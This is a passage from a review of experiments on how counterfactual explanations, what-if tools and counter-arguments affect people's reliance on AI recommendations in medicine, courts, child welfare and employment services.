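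The students' pattern isn't good evidence of scrutiny either, because participants had already given a first rating. Suppose there are only two possible ratings and people's first ratings are right 80% of the time. Someone who always follows the model accepts every output, while someone who always sticks to their first rating accepts 80% of the right outputs and 20% of the wrong ones, without looking at anything again. If counterfactuals turn 70% of followers into people who stick to their first rating, acceptance falls by 0.7 × 20 = 14 points for right outputs and 0.7 × 80 = 56 points for wrong ones. The students' figures were 13 and 56. The 80% and 70% are assumptions, but the example shows that general doubt about the model can look very selective when people return to first ratings that are usually right.

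The content of the counterfactuals also makes doubt a plausible explanation. The software could change only features that the model's feature analysis had already identified as important, so the counterfactuals didn't direct people to any part of the movement missing from the chart. They added the size of the change needed, in units that nobody can judge by eye from a video. People who learned that a modest change in two joint angles would switch the model's output from "full" to "limited" may have decided that the model was fragile.

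Participants' trust fell from 74 out of 100 with the chart alone to 45 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew see this as better calibration, since the model was right only 37.5% of the time. But they had chosen the videos to make it fail that often, so anything that lowered trust would have looked like an improvement. On the full set of recordings, the model's F1 score was about 93 for the range of movement and 79 for compensation.

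With a more accurate model, the same loss of trust could do harm. If a is the share of outputs that are right, and acceptance falls by the amounts in the table, the change in the share of correct decisions is

(1 − a) × fall on wrong outputs − a × fall on right outputs

For the students this is 0.56(1 − a) − 0.13a, which becomes negative when the model is right more than about 81% of the time. For the therapists, it becomes negative above about 52%. If the model were right 90% of the time, the therapists would make about 23 fewer correct decisions in every 100 with counterfactuals. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because people would have less reason to doubt a model that rarely made mistakes, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of videos.

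When the model was wrong and counterfactuals were shown, participants' final ratings agreed less with one another than their first ratings had, by 7.9 points among therapists and 15.25 among students. With the chart alone, agreement rose slightly because more people adopted the same mistake. If the counterfactuals had helped people see what was really in the video, their ratings should have moved closer together. The drop in agreement is consistent with some people following the model and others refusing to.

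Some participants may still have looked again. Both displays required a rating before showing the model's answer, which is a form of cognitive forcing, so the experiment doesn't show how counterfactuals affect people who see the answer straight away. It also had no control for the added text. A third display could provide one by pairing the feature chart with a plain warning that the model is often wrong. If the warning led to the same rejections as the counterfactuals, general doubt would be enough to explain the rejections. The researchers could also record how often participants replay the video, and whether they replay the part that shows the joint named in the explanation.

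### Prescriptions, diagnoses and X-rays

A larger study of prescribing gives less reason to think that counterfactuals help people catch mistakes. For *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2022) recruited 41 medical practitioners who often used decision-support software. According to Lu's *Clinical decision support*, participants confirmed or rejected prescriptions on a realistic mock-up that showed the patient's profile and the AI's recommendation, which was sometimes wrong. Each participant worked under five conditions: no explanation, counterfactuals, similar cases, the reasons for the particular recommendation, and the model's general logic.

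Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) summarise Naiseh and colleagues' results in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a review of ten studies. Participants found counterfactuals and similar cases easier to understand than the other explanations. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with an explanation, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations. This is nearly the opposite of Lee and Chew's result, and it matches the prediction that an explanation can increase trust without increasing scrutiny. The results may differ because Lee and Chew compared counterfactuals with another type of explanation, whereas Naiseh and colleagues included a condition with no explanation. Counterfactuals could make people more likely to accept recommendations than no explanation would, but less likely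 than a feature chart would.

An earlier study by the same team suggests why explanations failed to help. Sixteen physicians and pharmacists thought aloud while screening prescriptions with five types of explanation, including counterfactuals. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the participants made two kinds of error. They skipped explanations that seemed redundant, complicated or irrelevant, or that slowed them down. They also misapplied explanations by misunderstanding them or by searching them for confirmation of what they already thought. The team counted an error only if it occurred with all five types, so clear wording alone probably won't prevent these errors. Naiseh (2021), in *C-XAI*, treats them as partly a problem of interface design and proposes a method for finding the display features that encourage them.

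Doctors also seem to want some other kinds of information more than counterfactuals. Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, gave six Dutch paediatricians the file of a fictitious seven-year-old girl with signs of ADHD. All six diagnosed ADHD. They then imagined two situations, one in which software agreed and one in which it found no abnormality, and rated 20 kinds of information from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important). The counterfactual, which was the likely diagnosis if a feature had been different, was among the five lowest-rated items, with a median of 3 or less in at least one situation. Evidence for and against the diagnosis had a median of 5 in both situations, as did information that would make the diagnosis more certain, such as missing answers about impulsive behaviour.

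That last item is close to a counterfactual but serves re-examination better, because it tells the doctor which fact to find instead of describing a different child. A counterfactual that only changes features the tool already has can't do this. The preference for evidence on both sides also suggests that these doctors wanted help with criticising a diagnosis, and in interviews they valued being able to compare the evidence for several diagnoses. But six people's ratings of an imaginary system don't show what they would do with a real one. Opinions on counterfactuals varied a lot. One paediatrician's median rating for the two counterfactual items was 4 and another's was 2. When the researchers later showed the same six doctors mock-up screens, one didn't find the counterfactual screen understandable.

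Counterfactuals have done better with medical images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment with 118 people that compared counterfactual images with maps highlighting the regions that influenced the model. A counterfactual image is a version of the original, altered so that the model would classify it differently. Participants rated the counterfactual images higher on every measure, including trust and satisfaction. Comparing two pictures is probably easier than comparing a patient's chart with a list of altered readings. But higher trust doesn't mean that people checked more. In the stroke experiment, participants rejected more of the model's mistakes with the display they trusted less.

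### Facts that can still change

The judges in the think-aloud study dismissed counterfactuals because the changes hadn't happened and a defendant's record could no longer change. Clinicians have less reason to dismiss them. A nurse who reads that slower breathing would remove an alert can count the patient's breaths again in a minute, and a physician can try to treat whatever is making the patient breathe fast. A second look is quick and likely to turn up something new, since the patient may have changed since a reading taken three hours ago. A pharmacist can also ask for a missing test result before confirming a prescription.

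A clinician who assumes that whatever lowers the model's score also helps the patient could act on that mistake at the bedside, whereas a judge who misreads a counterfactual in the same way cannot change a missed hearing. One of the counterfactuals that Brown and colleagues used included less supplied oxygen. Staff can turn down the oxygen immediately, and this might lower the score, but the patient is getting extra oxygen because of the illness and could be harmed by losing it.

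Physicians and nurses may also want different things from an explanation. Brown and colleagues cite earlier research in which physicians wanted insight into a patient's condition and nurses wanted information they could act on directly. In their own study, physicians rated explanations as more important after using them. Their average rating rose from 1.50 to 1.89 on a scale that ends at 2, while the nurses' average stayed at 1.0. The researchers suggest that nurses have less use for explanations because they follow set protocols more often. The two professions did not differ significantly in how often they changed their rankings.

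These experiments gave clinicians almost no opportunity to act. The deteriorating patients were synthetic, the stroke patients appeared only on video, and the girl with signs of ADHD was fictional. A therapist who doubted a rating couldn't ask the patient to lift the cup again. The judges were in much the same position. The studies may therefore underestimate how often counterfactuals would lead to a check on a real ward. Hospital records usually show when staff took each reading, so researchers could add counterfactuals to a random half of alerts and count how often staff retake the named measurement soon afterwards, leaving out readings that the ward's protocol requires after every alert.

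## Experiments with what-if tools and counter-arguments

In most experiments so far, software chose the counterfactual and people could only read it. Other designs let people choose the change themselves or discuss the counterfactual with a chatbot. Still others give people an argument against the recommendation, or contrast the recommendation with the answer they would probably have given. People liked editing a case but caught no more of the model's mistakes that way. Arguments against the recommendation did better, at least when people saw them only some of the time.

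### Editing the case

A what-if tool shows a copy of the case, lets the user change its features, and updates the prediction. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) lists several clinical systems that work this way, including some for risk screening and diagnosis. It also warns that features can be correlated. Heart rate often rises with blood pressure, so a user who changes only one may get a prediction for a very unusual patient.

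With such a tool, people can answer questions that a fixed list of counterfactuals doesn't cover. The judge who questioned a young defendant's new-arrest score, for example, could have raised the defendant's age and seen the score fall, even though the recommendation stayed the same.

For *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan recruited 1,296 people for each of three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and guessing someone's profession from a short biography. Participants practised on a few cases and then judged 20 more.

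The simpler kind of help showed the AI's prediction and coloured each feature by the direction it pushed that prediction. The interactive kind added sliders and menus for editing the defendant's profile and a table of the model's weights. Six groups of 216 people got different combinations, such as interactive help during practice but none afterwards.

On both crime tasks, no group, with or without AI, was significantly more accurate than any other. On the biographies, seeing the AI's predictions helped, but the interactive version helped no more than the static one and did not lead people to accept fewer wrong predictions. The model for the pretrial task was trained only on defendants aged 25 or over. For defendants in that age range, people who had the interactive tool throughout agreed with the AI significantly more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

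People with the interactive version were still more likely to call the AI's help useful on the crime tasks. They also spent longer on the study, a median of 12 minutes compared with 7 for the other groups, though they probably spent part of the extra time learning to use the controls.

At the end, participants named the three features that had most influenced their own predictions. On the pretrial task, people who had used the interactive tool named age and type of offense more often than those with static help, and prior convictions less often. On the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often and the severity of the charge less often.

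If these reports are accurate, the tool did lead people to re-examine how much weight they gave to features. On the pretrial task, the change was for the worse, because prior convictions were among the three features most closely related to the outcome and age was not. Liu and colleagues worry that the tool reinforced existing biases. On the reoffending task, though, race was one of the three strongest predictors and the model used it, so some participants may have learned from the tool to consider race. It would be bad for judges to learn this, and the researchers advise against including race in a real model. The interactive groups also saw numerical weights that the static groups didn't, so it is unclear whether editing the profiles caused the difference.

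In an earlier pilot, 15 students thought aloud as they worked. Some hardly touched the interactive tool, while others played with it at great length. One commented, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Another used it on the first few cases to learn where the AI's predictions changed, and then felt no need for it. Both kinds of user treated the tool as a way to study the model, which didn't require them to look more closely at the defendant.

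### Child welfare screeners

Professionals might benefit more from a what-if tool because they bring their own questions to a case. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with child welfare screeners in a Colorado county, who decide which reports of suspected abuse the county investigates. A model with 461 features scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years.

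In interviews, the screeners wanted to know what could change about a child to reduce the risk. The researchers built a page called Sandbox, where screeners could change up to four features at a time and see the new score. The page also listed the score after reversing each yes/no feature on its own, which is close to a printed list of counterfactuals. Another page showed feature attributions.

Thirteen screeners then completed 73 case analyses with the tool. They called the attributions helpful in 91.8% of these analyses and the Sandbox helpful in 16.4%, or 12 analyses. The attributions had an advantage because they were on the default page, but the gap is very large for people who had asked for what-if explanations.

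Zytek and colleagues suggest several reasons. Screening teams spend only five to ten minutes on a case, and experimenting is useful only to someone with a specific question. The list of reversed features may also have told screeners little that the attributions didn't. A small calculation shows how far this is true for a linear model like theirs. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and applies to 10% of children. The usual attribution for a linear model is the weight times the difference from the average:

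| | Attribution | Effect of reversing the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Child has the feature | 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8 | −2 |
| Child doesn't have it | 2 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.2 | +2 |

The two displays give nearly the same information about a feature the child has. They differ mainly on features the child lacks, where the Sandbox shows how much worse the score would be if something bad had happened. Judges in the think-aloud study did not find that kind of hypothetical useful either.

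The screeners also worried that people might mistake the Sandbox for advice on what to do about a family, or for a description of what causes abuse. They thought it would be more useful to supervisors who review predictions and decisions afterwards. Supervisors would probably have more time, and a surprising decision would give them a specific question to investigate.

The project's clearest example of a score prompting a second look came before the researchers had built any of these tools. In a practice session that used real past cases and showed only the risk score, one team said a high score made them think harder and "take another look" at the history. Another team was surprised by a low score but didn't reconsider its decision.

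The later trial may also have included errors by accident. The abuse reports were real, apart from the names, but software had generated the values of the model's features, so the two probably contradicted each other in places. The researchers sorted 53 of the screeners' comments about trust into themes. Two concerned confusing information, and the paper's example mentions discrepancies between the referral and the tool. Screeners may have noticed more discrepancies than they wrote down, because they were asked about trust, not errors.

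### Arguments against the recommendation

People using a what-if tool have to find the weak points of a recommendation themselves, while a counter-explanation gives them one. Srinivasan and Thomason tested counter-explanations in *Adjust for Trust* with laypeople answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing synthetic patients. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an initial answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

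In one example, a seven-year-old boy has a fever, a change in his voice, and pain in his right tonsil and under his jaw. The AI's suggested diagnosis is acute laryngitis, but the counter-explanation is that the location of the pain might indicate tonsillitis or pharyngitis. The doctor can weigh the pain as evidence about this boy, whereas a counterfactual might describe a hypothetical boy with a normal voice.

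One group saw counter-explanations only after rating their trust at 9 or 10, one saw them every time, and one never saw them. The selective version reduced over-reliance at moments of high trust by 10–23%. It also reduced the sum of the rates of accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones by 19–36% across settings. The 36% reduction is larger than any reduction in over-reliance, so people in at least one setting must also have rejected fewer right answers.

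These participants seem to have become better at telling good advice from bad. General doubt about the AI can't explain that result, because the figures cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. In those cases, someone who sticks to first answers more often will reject more of the AI's right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. The result is stronger evidence of scrutiny than any from the experiments with counterfactuals.

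The arguments may have helped them do this. A language model wrote an argument against every option, including the correct ones. One question asks which property makes water good at dissolving salts. The correct answer is its strong polarity, and the model argued against it that a low pH could also help dissolve certain salts. A reader might reasonably conclude from such a weak objection that the answer is sound. Arguments against wrong answers were presumably stronger on average. A counterfactual gives no such clue, because it describes the tool's behavior accurately whether or not the record is correct.

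However, the samples were small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each group, and many participants rarely reported high trust. When the researchers calculated results for each person, most conditions had fewer than five people with enough high-trust cases for the combined measure.

People who saw counter-explanations every time benefited less, and in the setting where the AI was overconfident, they did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw one. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people read the arguments less closely when they always appear. The groups may also not be comparable at these moments, because someone who still gives the AI a 9 after reading objections to 20 of its answers is probably unusually trusting to begin with.

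A counterfactual printed beside every risk score resembles the version that people saw every time, so judges may well skim it in routine cases where they have high trust in the tool. But a court could not easily copy the selective version. Participants in the experiment learned the correct answer after each problem and then reported their trust, while judges may wait months to learn whether a defendant returns to court, and never learn what a detained defendant would have done. The researchers also tried to infer trust from each person's past answers, but the best of their five methods had an F1 score of just under 0.5 for detecting high trust (1 is perfect).

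A court could instead choose which cases get a counterfactual, for example by printing one only if removing a single checkable entry would lower the recommendation by two levels. But judges might then assume that the entries in a report without a counterfactual need no checking.

In a third approach, Srinivasan and Thomason had a real language model attempt each science question ten times. At moments of high trust, participants saw an argument for the other answer if at least one attempt had reached it. Over-reliance at these moments was 42%, compared with 56% in a group that never saw such arguments. An advantage of this method is that it raises doubts only where the model's attempts disagree, but it would miss any error the model makes consistently.

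### Contrast with the likely human answer

Counter-explanations are the same whatever the reader believes. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* describes explanations that start from the answer people would probably give. Buçinca, who also led the experiment on meals, and her colleagues asked 628 online participants to pick the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One of these people, Natalie, is 62 and wants stronger muscles and more flexibility. Participants read in the explanation that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that the AI suggests pilates because it does more for flexibility.

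To predict the likely human answer, the researchers used a formula that scores how well an exercise y suits a person x:

score = w · g(x, y)

Here g(x, y) is a list of numbers that measure how well the exercise matches the person's fitness, goals and preferences, and w is a list of weights. One set of weights was fitted to an exercise scientist's rankings and another to the choices of laypeople who had no help. The likely human answer is the exercise, other than the AI's suggestion, that scores highest under the laypeople's weights.

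The explanation then compares the two exercises under the expert's weights, one aspect at a time. For each aspect k, the difference is

wₖ × [gₖ(x, AI's choice) − gₖ(x, likely human choice)]

A positive difference favours the AI's choice and a negative one favours the human choice. The explanation omits aspects where the difference is zero, and a language model puts the rest into words.

Participants answered five questions alone, 14 with their group's kind of help, and five more alone. These are the shares of correct answers, adjusted for how well people did at the start:

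| Group | During the 14 questions | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 57% | 43% |

Contrasts with the predicted answer taught people significantly more than one-sided reasons did, without a significant loss of accuracy. People had no AI answer to copy on the final questions, so their results there are good evidence that they learned the content. But they learned something general, such as what pilates is good for. A judge taught in this way that missed hearings matter more than the current charge would weigh them differently in the next case, without checking whether the record of missed hearings was correct.

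The contrasts didn't reduce over-reliance. In all four groups with an AI, people followed its wrong suggestions more than half of the time. The experiment gave them little chance to do better. Whenever the AI was wrong, it suggested the wrong answer that laypeople were most likely to choose, and the explanation compared this with their second most likely wrong answer, so the correct exercise never came up. Some participants would have chosen the same wrong answer without the AI, so not all of this agreement was reliance.

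Applying the method to judges would require a model of how they decide without a risk score. The Utah trial of the Public Safety Assessment could supply the data, since it included thousands of such decisions. A judge might then read that most judges would release this defendant with a monthly phone call, but that the tool recommends closer supervision because of two missed hearings. Unlike a counterfactual, this explanation would show why the tool's recommendation differs from what most judges would decide without describing a different defendant. It could also pressure judges to do what most of their colleagues do.

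### Chatbots that explain counterfactuals

In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) let people discuss counterfactuals with a chatbot. The 34 participants played patients at risk of heart disease. The chatbot's software generated counterfactuals with DiCE, filtered out impractical ones, and turned the rest into advice. Participants could ask for reasons, propose other changes, or object that a suggestion was unrealistic.

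Most of the 34 participants completed the tasks. For example, 32 found ways to lower a patient's risk, and 30 worked out the effect of a particular change. The study had no group without the chatbot, so it can't show how much the conversation helped. About 65% of the participants who had used chatbots before checked the advice against charts of the patient's health data, compared with 29% of the novices. The novices tended to thank the chatbot and move on. One participant trusted it because they "did not notice anything that could lead me to mistrust it".

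Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect over-reliance among the novices but didn't measure it. The charts are at least closer to the facts of the case than another explanation of the model would be. Logs of who opens them indicate checking more directly than trust ratings do.

The filter can hide a model's flaws from decision-makers by turning every counterfactual into sensible advice. The researchers give the example of a counterfactual that advises an overweight patient to exercise less. A chatbot should not pass this on to patients, but a doctor would have good reason to see it, because it shows that the model has learned something odd.

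### Timing, effort and content

Some of the benefit of counter-explanations may come from the time people spend on them. In another experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason showed no counter-explanation but made people wait ten seconds before their final answer whenever their trust was high. The wait also reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy on the science questions. The researchers didn't compare it directly with counter-explanations, so it's unclear how much the arguments add beyond the extra time.

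Extra time and effort are not enough, though. The people who edited defendants' profiles spent the longest and decided no better. They could see what the model would predict for someone else, but they got no new evidence about the defendant. The exercise experiment gives the best evidence that content matters, because people saw the one-sided reasons and the predicted contrasts at the same point in each task, and the contrasts were not designed to be longer. It is less certain that the quality of the contrast made the difference, because contrasts with the predicted human answer beat contrasts with a random exercise by six points, which was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

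Whether people answer before or after seeing an explanation may matter less than the experiment on meals suggested. In the exercise experiment, people who answered first followed wrong suggestions about as often as everyone else. The researchers think that an explanation aimed at someone's own answer may be persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of answering first. These participants also felt less competent and less free in their choices. In Spillner and colleagues' study of student dropout, people who took longer over their first answer were less likely to let the AI change it, but this doesn't show that they checked it again.

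The judges in the think-aloud study also saw explanations only after deciding, which might be why they ignored them. The exercise experiment makes timing less likely to be the whole reason, because people who saw a contrast after committing to an answer still learned significantly more than people with no AI. The contrast addressed the choice the person had just made, while the judges read about a hypothetical change to the defendant's record.

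## Field and survey studies of which features seem relevant

The judges in the think-aloud study dismissed counterfactuals as irrelevant, as did some participants in the online pretrial experiment. But people might not look into a change even if it seemed relevant. Counsellors at a public employment service made worse decisions when an explanation listed a feature that clashed with their beliefs, and felt more confident when the explanation matched them. Surveys show which counterfactuals people like, but not whether people check what those counterfactuals mention.

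### Three questions about a displayed change

Suppose a tool rates a 30-year-old jobseeker as having a high risk of long-term unemployment, and adds that the risk would be medium if she had no college degree. Her counsellor could ask three things about the degree:

1. Does the model use this feature?
2. Is it true of this person?
3. Should it count in this decision?

The counterfactual shows only whether the model uses the degree. To find out whether she has one, the counsellor must ask her or look at the certificate. Whether a degree should raise anyone's estimated risk depends on how graduates fare in the local job market, and perhaps on whether it is fair to treat them differently. These three questions can have different answers. For example, a clerk may have entered a six-week course as a degree, so the model uses false information. Or the degree may be real, but the model may have learned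 its weight during a recession that hit graduates unusually hard.

A counsellor who asks only whether the model uses a feature learns about the tool but does not re-examine the case. People can also mistake a feature the model uses for a cause of the outcome. In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) warn that someone who sees "aged over 56" among the reasons for a high risk will probably take age for a real cause of unemployment, although the explanation describes only the model.

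Surveys that ask whether an explanation is relevant or satisfying combine three questions. A low rating could mean that people doubt the model uses the feature, suspect the record is wrong, or object to using the feature.

### A clash over college education

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in the public employment service of a European Union country. Counsellors there must rate each new jobseeker's risk of being involuntarily unemployed for a year or more as low, medium or high. A model gave them a suggested rating and a probability. The 79 counsellors at three randomly chosen job centres also saw feature attributions, while the 77 counsellors at three other centres saw no explanation.

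When the rating was high, the attributions were the six features that had raised the risk most. Counsellors could keep or change the rating, and then stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

The researchers looked at the centres without attributions to find out where the counsellors and the model disagreed. They fitted one simple model to the algorithm's ratings and another to the changes that counsellors made. College education stood out because the algorithm tended to rate graduates as higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings. This suggests that counsellors believed graduates were at lower risk than the algorithm indicated, but the belief is inferred from their behaviour as a group, and some of them may have thought otherwise.

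The main analysis covers 5,728 high ratings. The effect of attributions on how often the final rating was correct is the sum of coefficients from the paper's regressions, in percentage points. At the centres without attributions, "college among the six" means that college would have appeared if counsellors had seen attributions.

| | College not among the six features | College among the six features |
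|---|---|---|
| All high ratings | −3.5 | −13.9 |
| High ratings that counsellors kept | −2.4 | −7.3 |
| High ratings that counsellors changed | +2.3 | −19.2 |

The extra loss of 10.4 points when college appeared was significant (p < 0.001), and most of it came from ratings that counsellors changed. Wan and colleagues think the clash drew attention to college and away from other features that mattered.

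An invented example shows how this could happen. Of 100 graduates with a high rating, 30 will find work within a year. Counsellors without attributions lower 20 of the ratings, and 12 of those people find work. The counsellors are right in these 12 cases and in 62 of the 80 they leave at high. Counsellors who see the degree listed, and object to it, lower another 20 ratings, but only 4 of those people find work. They are right in 16 of the 40 cases they lower and 46 of the 60 they leave at high. Accuracy falls from 74% to 62% overall, and from 60% to 40% among the lowered ratings, because these counsellors considered whether a degree should count rather than whether each graduate had good prospects. The paper doesn't report how often counsellors changed ratings with and without attributions, which would help to test this account.

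The attributions also affected confidence. When college appeared and counsellors kept the high rating, they were about 0.17 points more confident than counsellors without attributions, though no more accurate. When they changed the rating, they were about 0.06 points less confident.

The study collected 5,728 ratings, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with that many independent observations because the researchers randomised only six centres. There are 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in 20. Comparing cases with and without college accounts for some centres having better counsellors overall, but not for graduates having particular trouble finding work at some centres. The covid pandemic also began during the experiment and could have changed graduates' prospects. Wan and colleagues accept that in other circumstances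 the counsellors' beliefs might contain useful information that the model lacks.

The 2022 paper on the same experiment looks instead at whether explanations agree with counsellors' beliefs. Wan and colleagues identified the seven features that most influenced the counsellors' final ratings, such as age and receiving a social integration subsidy. Attributions raised confidence by 0.28 points more when they included at least four of these features than when they included none. The difference shrank to 0.03 points when the comparison group also included attributions with one or two of them. Counsellors gave their ratings after seeing the algorithm's, so the seven features partly reflect how the algorithm weights features. Still, the result suggests that people become surer of a rating when the explanation matches what they already believe, even though they have learned nothing new about the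 jobseeker.

### From attributions to counterfactuals

Counterfactuals would probably have mentioned college less often. In the simple model the researchers fitted to the algorithm's ratings, the social integration subsidy counted about nine times as much as college, so removing a degree would change only borderline ratings.

When a counterfactual did include college, counsellors would be more likely to notice the clash, because they would read that the jobseeker would be a lower risk without her degree, rather than see the degree listed as one of six features. Some might then reject a rating that her other features support, which may be what happened with the attributions. The same mechanism therefore probably applies to counterfactuals, but the figure of 10 points doesn't.

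The researchers recorded only ratings and confidence, so the experiment also can't show whether the clash made anyone check a fact. Registration usually happened in person, so a counsellor could have asked what the jobseeker had studied and whether employers wanted it.

### Intuitions about features

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how people deal with such disagreements. They asked 26 participants, most of them with experience of machine learning, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 or to guess a profession from a short biography. Participants judged 16 cases alone, and then thought aloud as they judged the same cases with an AI's predictions, 6 of which were wrong. They saw feature attributions for half of the cases and, for the other half, two similar people from the training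 data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

Participants overrode the AI for three kinds of reason:

- They had a strong view of the outcome. One knew that some truck drivers earn a lot and decided to ignore the AI.
- They disagreed with how the explanation treated a feature.
- They saw signs that the AI was unreliable, such as mistakes about both of the similar people.

Participants considered much more than whether a feature was relevant. One agreed that age mattered but was "surprised by the magnitude". Others thought a feature mattered only in combination with another, or read "engineer" as a particular kind of engineer. Some combined age, education and occupation into a career stage, which wasn't in the data. A counterfactual that changes one feature gives people little help with these judgments, because it doesn't show how the model combines that feature with the rest.

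People often accepted a prediction even when they disagreed with its explanation. In ten cases involving the biographies, participants who saw attributions gave up a correct first answer for the AI's wrong answer. In four of these, they had disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless. A few participants also rejected correct predictions that matched their own first answers, mainly because they disagreed with something in the attributions, such as the exact weight of a feature.

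The similar people were more useful. These are the combined results of both tasks for cases where the AI was wrong:

| | Feature attributions | Similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct first answer | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Replaced a wrong first answer with the correct one | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |

Six of those ten corrections came from the income task, which had only two possible answers, so those participants had first given the same wrong answer as the AI and then changed it. In five of the six cases, the AI had been wrong about both of the similar people. Participants who made corrections like these carefully compared the two people with the person they were judging, which is close to re-examination. Some answers may have changed only because people judged each case twice, but that would apply to the attributions as well. The numbers are small, and Chen and colleagues describe the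 analysis as exploratory.

A counterfactual also describes someone similar to the person being assessed, but this similar person is invented. Nobody knows whether the invented person earned more than $50,000, so the comparison can't reveal a mistake by the AI. A designer could avoid this problem by using a real past case as the counterfactual and showing what happened afterwards.

### What makes a counterfactual seem apt

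How apt people find a counterfactual may depend on whether they expected the result. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) summarises an experiment by Riveiro and Thill in which an AI classified texts. When the AI's answer matched people's expectations, they found factual explanations appropriate. When it didn't, they found neither factual nor counterfactual explanations appropriate. This fits poorly with the theory that people want contrasts, which implies that counterfactuals should be most welcome after a surprise. Perhaps a surprised person mainly wants a reason to believe the answer.

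Ramon and colleagues found in two studies, on targeted advertising and loan applications, that counterfactuals were unpopular except after a bad outcome, such as a refused loan. They had predicted this exception, partly because a counterfactual for a refusal describes how to get a good result. A "high risk" label is bad news for the defendant but not for the judge, so the exception may not extend to judges.

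For *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) asked 206 people to rate 30 counterfactuals for satisfaction and seven other qualities. According to one counterfactual, a 31-year-old divorced woman who works 20 hours a week must get a bachelor's degree to earn above average. The table shows how much higher satisfaction was, on a six-point scale, for each extra point on another quality, with the remaining qualities held constant.

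| Quality | Difference in satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Trust that the change would bring the outcome | 0.36 |
| Feasibility | 0.36 |
| Completeness | 0.17 |
| Consistency | 0.07 |
| Fairness | 0.02 (not significant) |

Together the seven qualities accounted for about three quarters of the variation in satisfaction. That figure may be too high, because the same people gave all the ratings, and someone who liked a counterfactual in general may have rated it higher on everything. Fairness may still have mattered to people despite its weak result. Every counterfactual they rated as unfair also got low satisfaction, and the other ratings may already have accounted for the effect.

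Feasibility and trust in this survey concern what the woman could achieve, not whether her record is correct or whether the model should use her education. A court that chose counterfactuals by such ratings would therefore choose badly. For example, nobody can undo a missed hearing, so a counterfactual that removes one might get 1 for feasibility, where a realistic change gets 5. That alone would lower predicted satisfaction by 4 × 0.36 ≈ 1.4 points, even though a judge can check that entry in the record.

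The type of feature also affects how well people follow an explanation. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 people to predict whether an app would classify drinkers as over the legal limit for driving. The app used each drinker's gender, weight, units of alcohol, time spent drinking and whether their stomach was full or empty. During 40 practice cases, one group read counterfactuals, such as that a drinker called Sarah would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another group read causal statements, such as that she was over the limit because she drank 4 units, and a third group read only the result. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without help.

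People predicted the app's answers more accurately for questions about gender or stomach fullness than for questions about quantities, and they improved with practice only on those two features. The pattern was similar for all three groups, so it doesn't show that counterfactuals in particular work better with categories. The advantage may come from having few possible values, since people also did better on units of alcohol than on weight or time, which took many more values. Simple features are evidently not enough to prevent misreading, because all eight judges misread the counterfactuals for the Public Safety Assessment, which already sorts its features into yes/no entries and a few bands.

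Presentation may matter less than hoped. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed counterfactuals to 252 people who played rejected loan applicants. The counterfactuals gave either single values or ranges, in a table, in sentences or on number lines. People shown ranges answered 9.2 of 12 questions about the lender's system correctly, compared with 5.5 for those shown single values, and were more satisfied and trusting. This fits the results for interval counterfactuals on house prices, although the ranges also contained more of the information the questions covered.

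The choice between table, sentences and number lines had no significant effect on understanding, satisfaction or trust. It did affect speed. People took about 6 minutes to answer the questions with number lines and 8 with sentences. The three displays had the same layout and colours, and everyone had practised with theirs, so a more radical redesign might still help judges.

Clear explanations also left many people unconvinced. In their comments, 69 of the 252 were confused about why the system had chosen those values. One found the explanation of the rejection clear but added, "WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense". Some explanations recommended asking for a larger loan, which seemed illogical to participants, and a few suspected that the lender was "predatory" or "sketchy". VanNostrand and colleagues point out that a bank might have a sensible reason, such as very small loans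 making no profit. These people understood that the model used the feature but wanted to know why it should count, which no counterfactual could explain.

### What applicants can change and decision-makers can check

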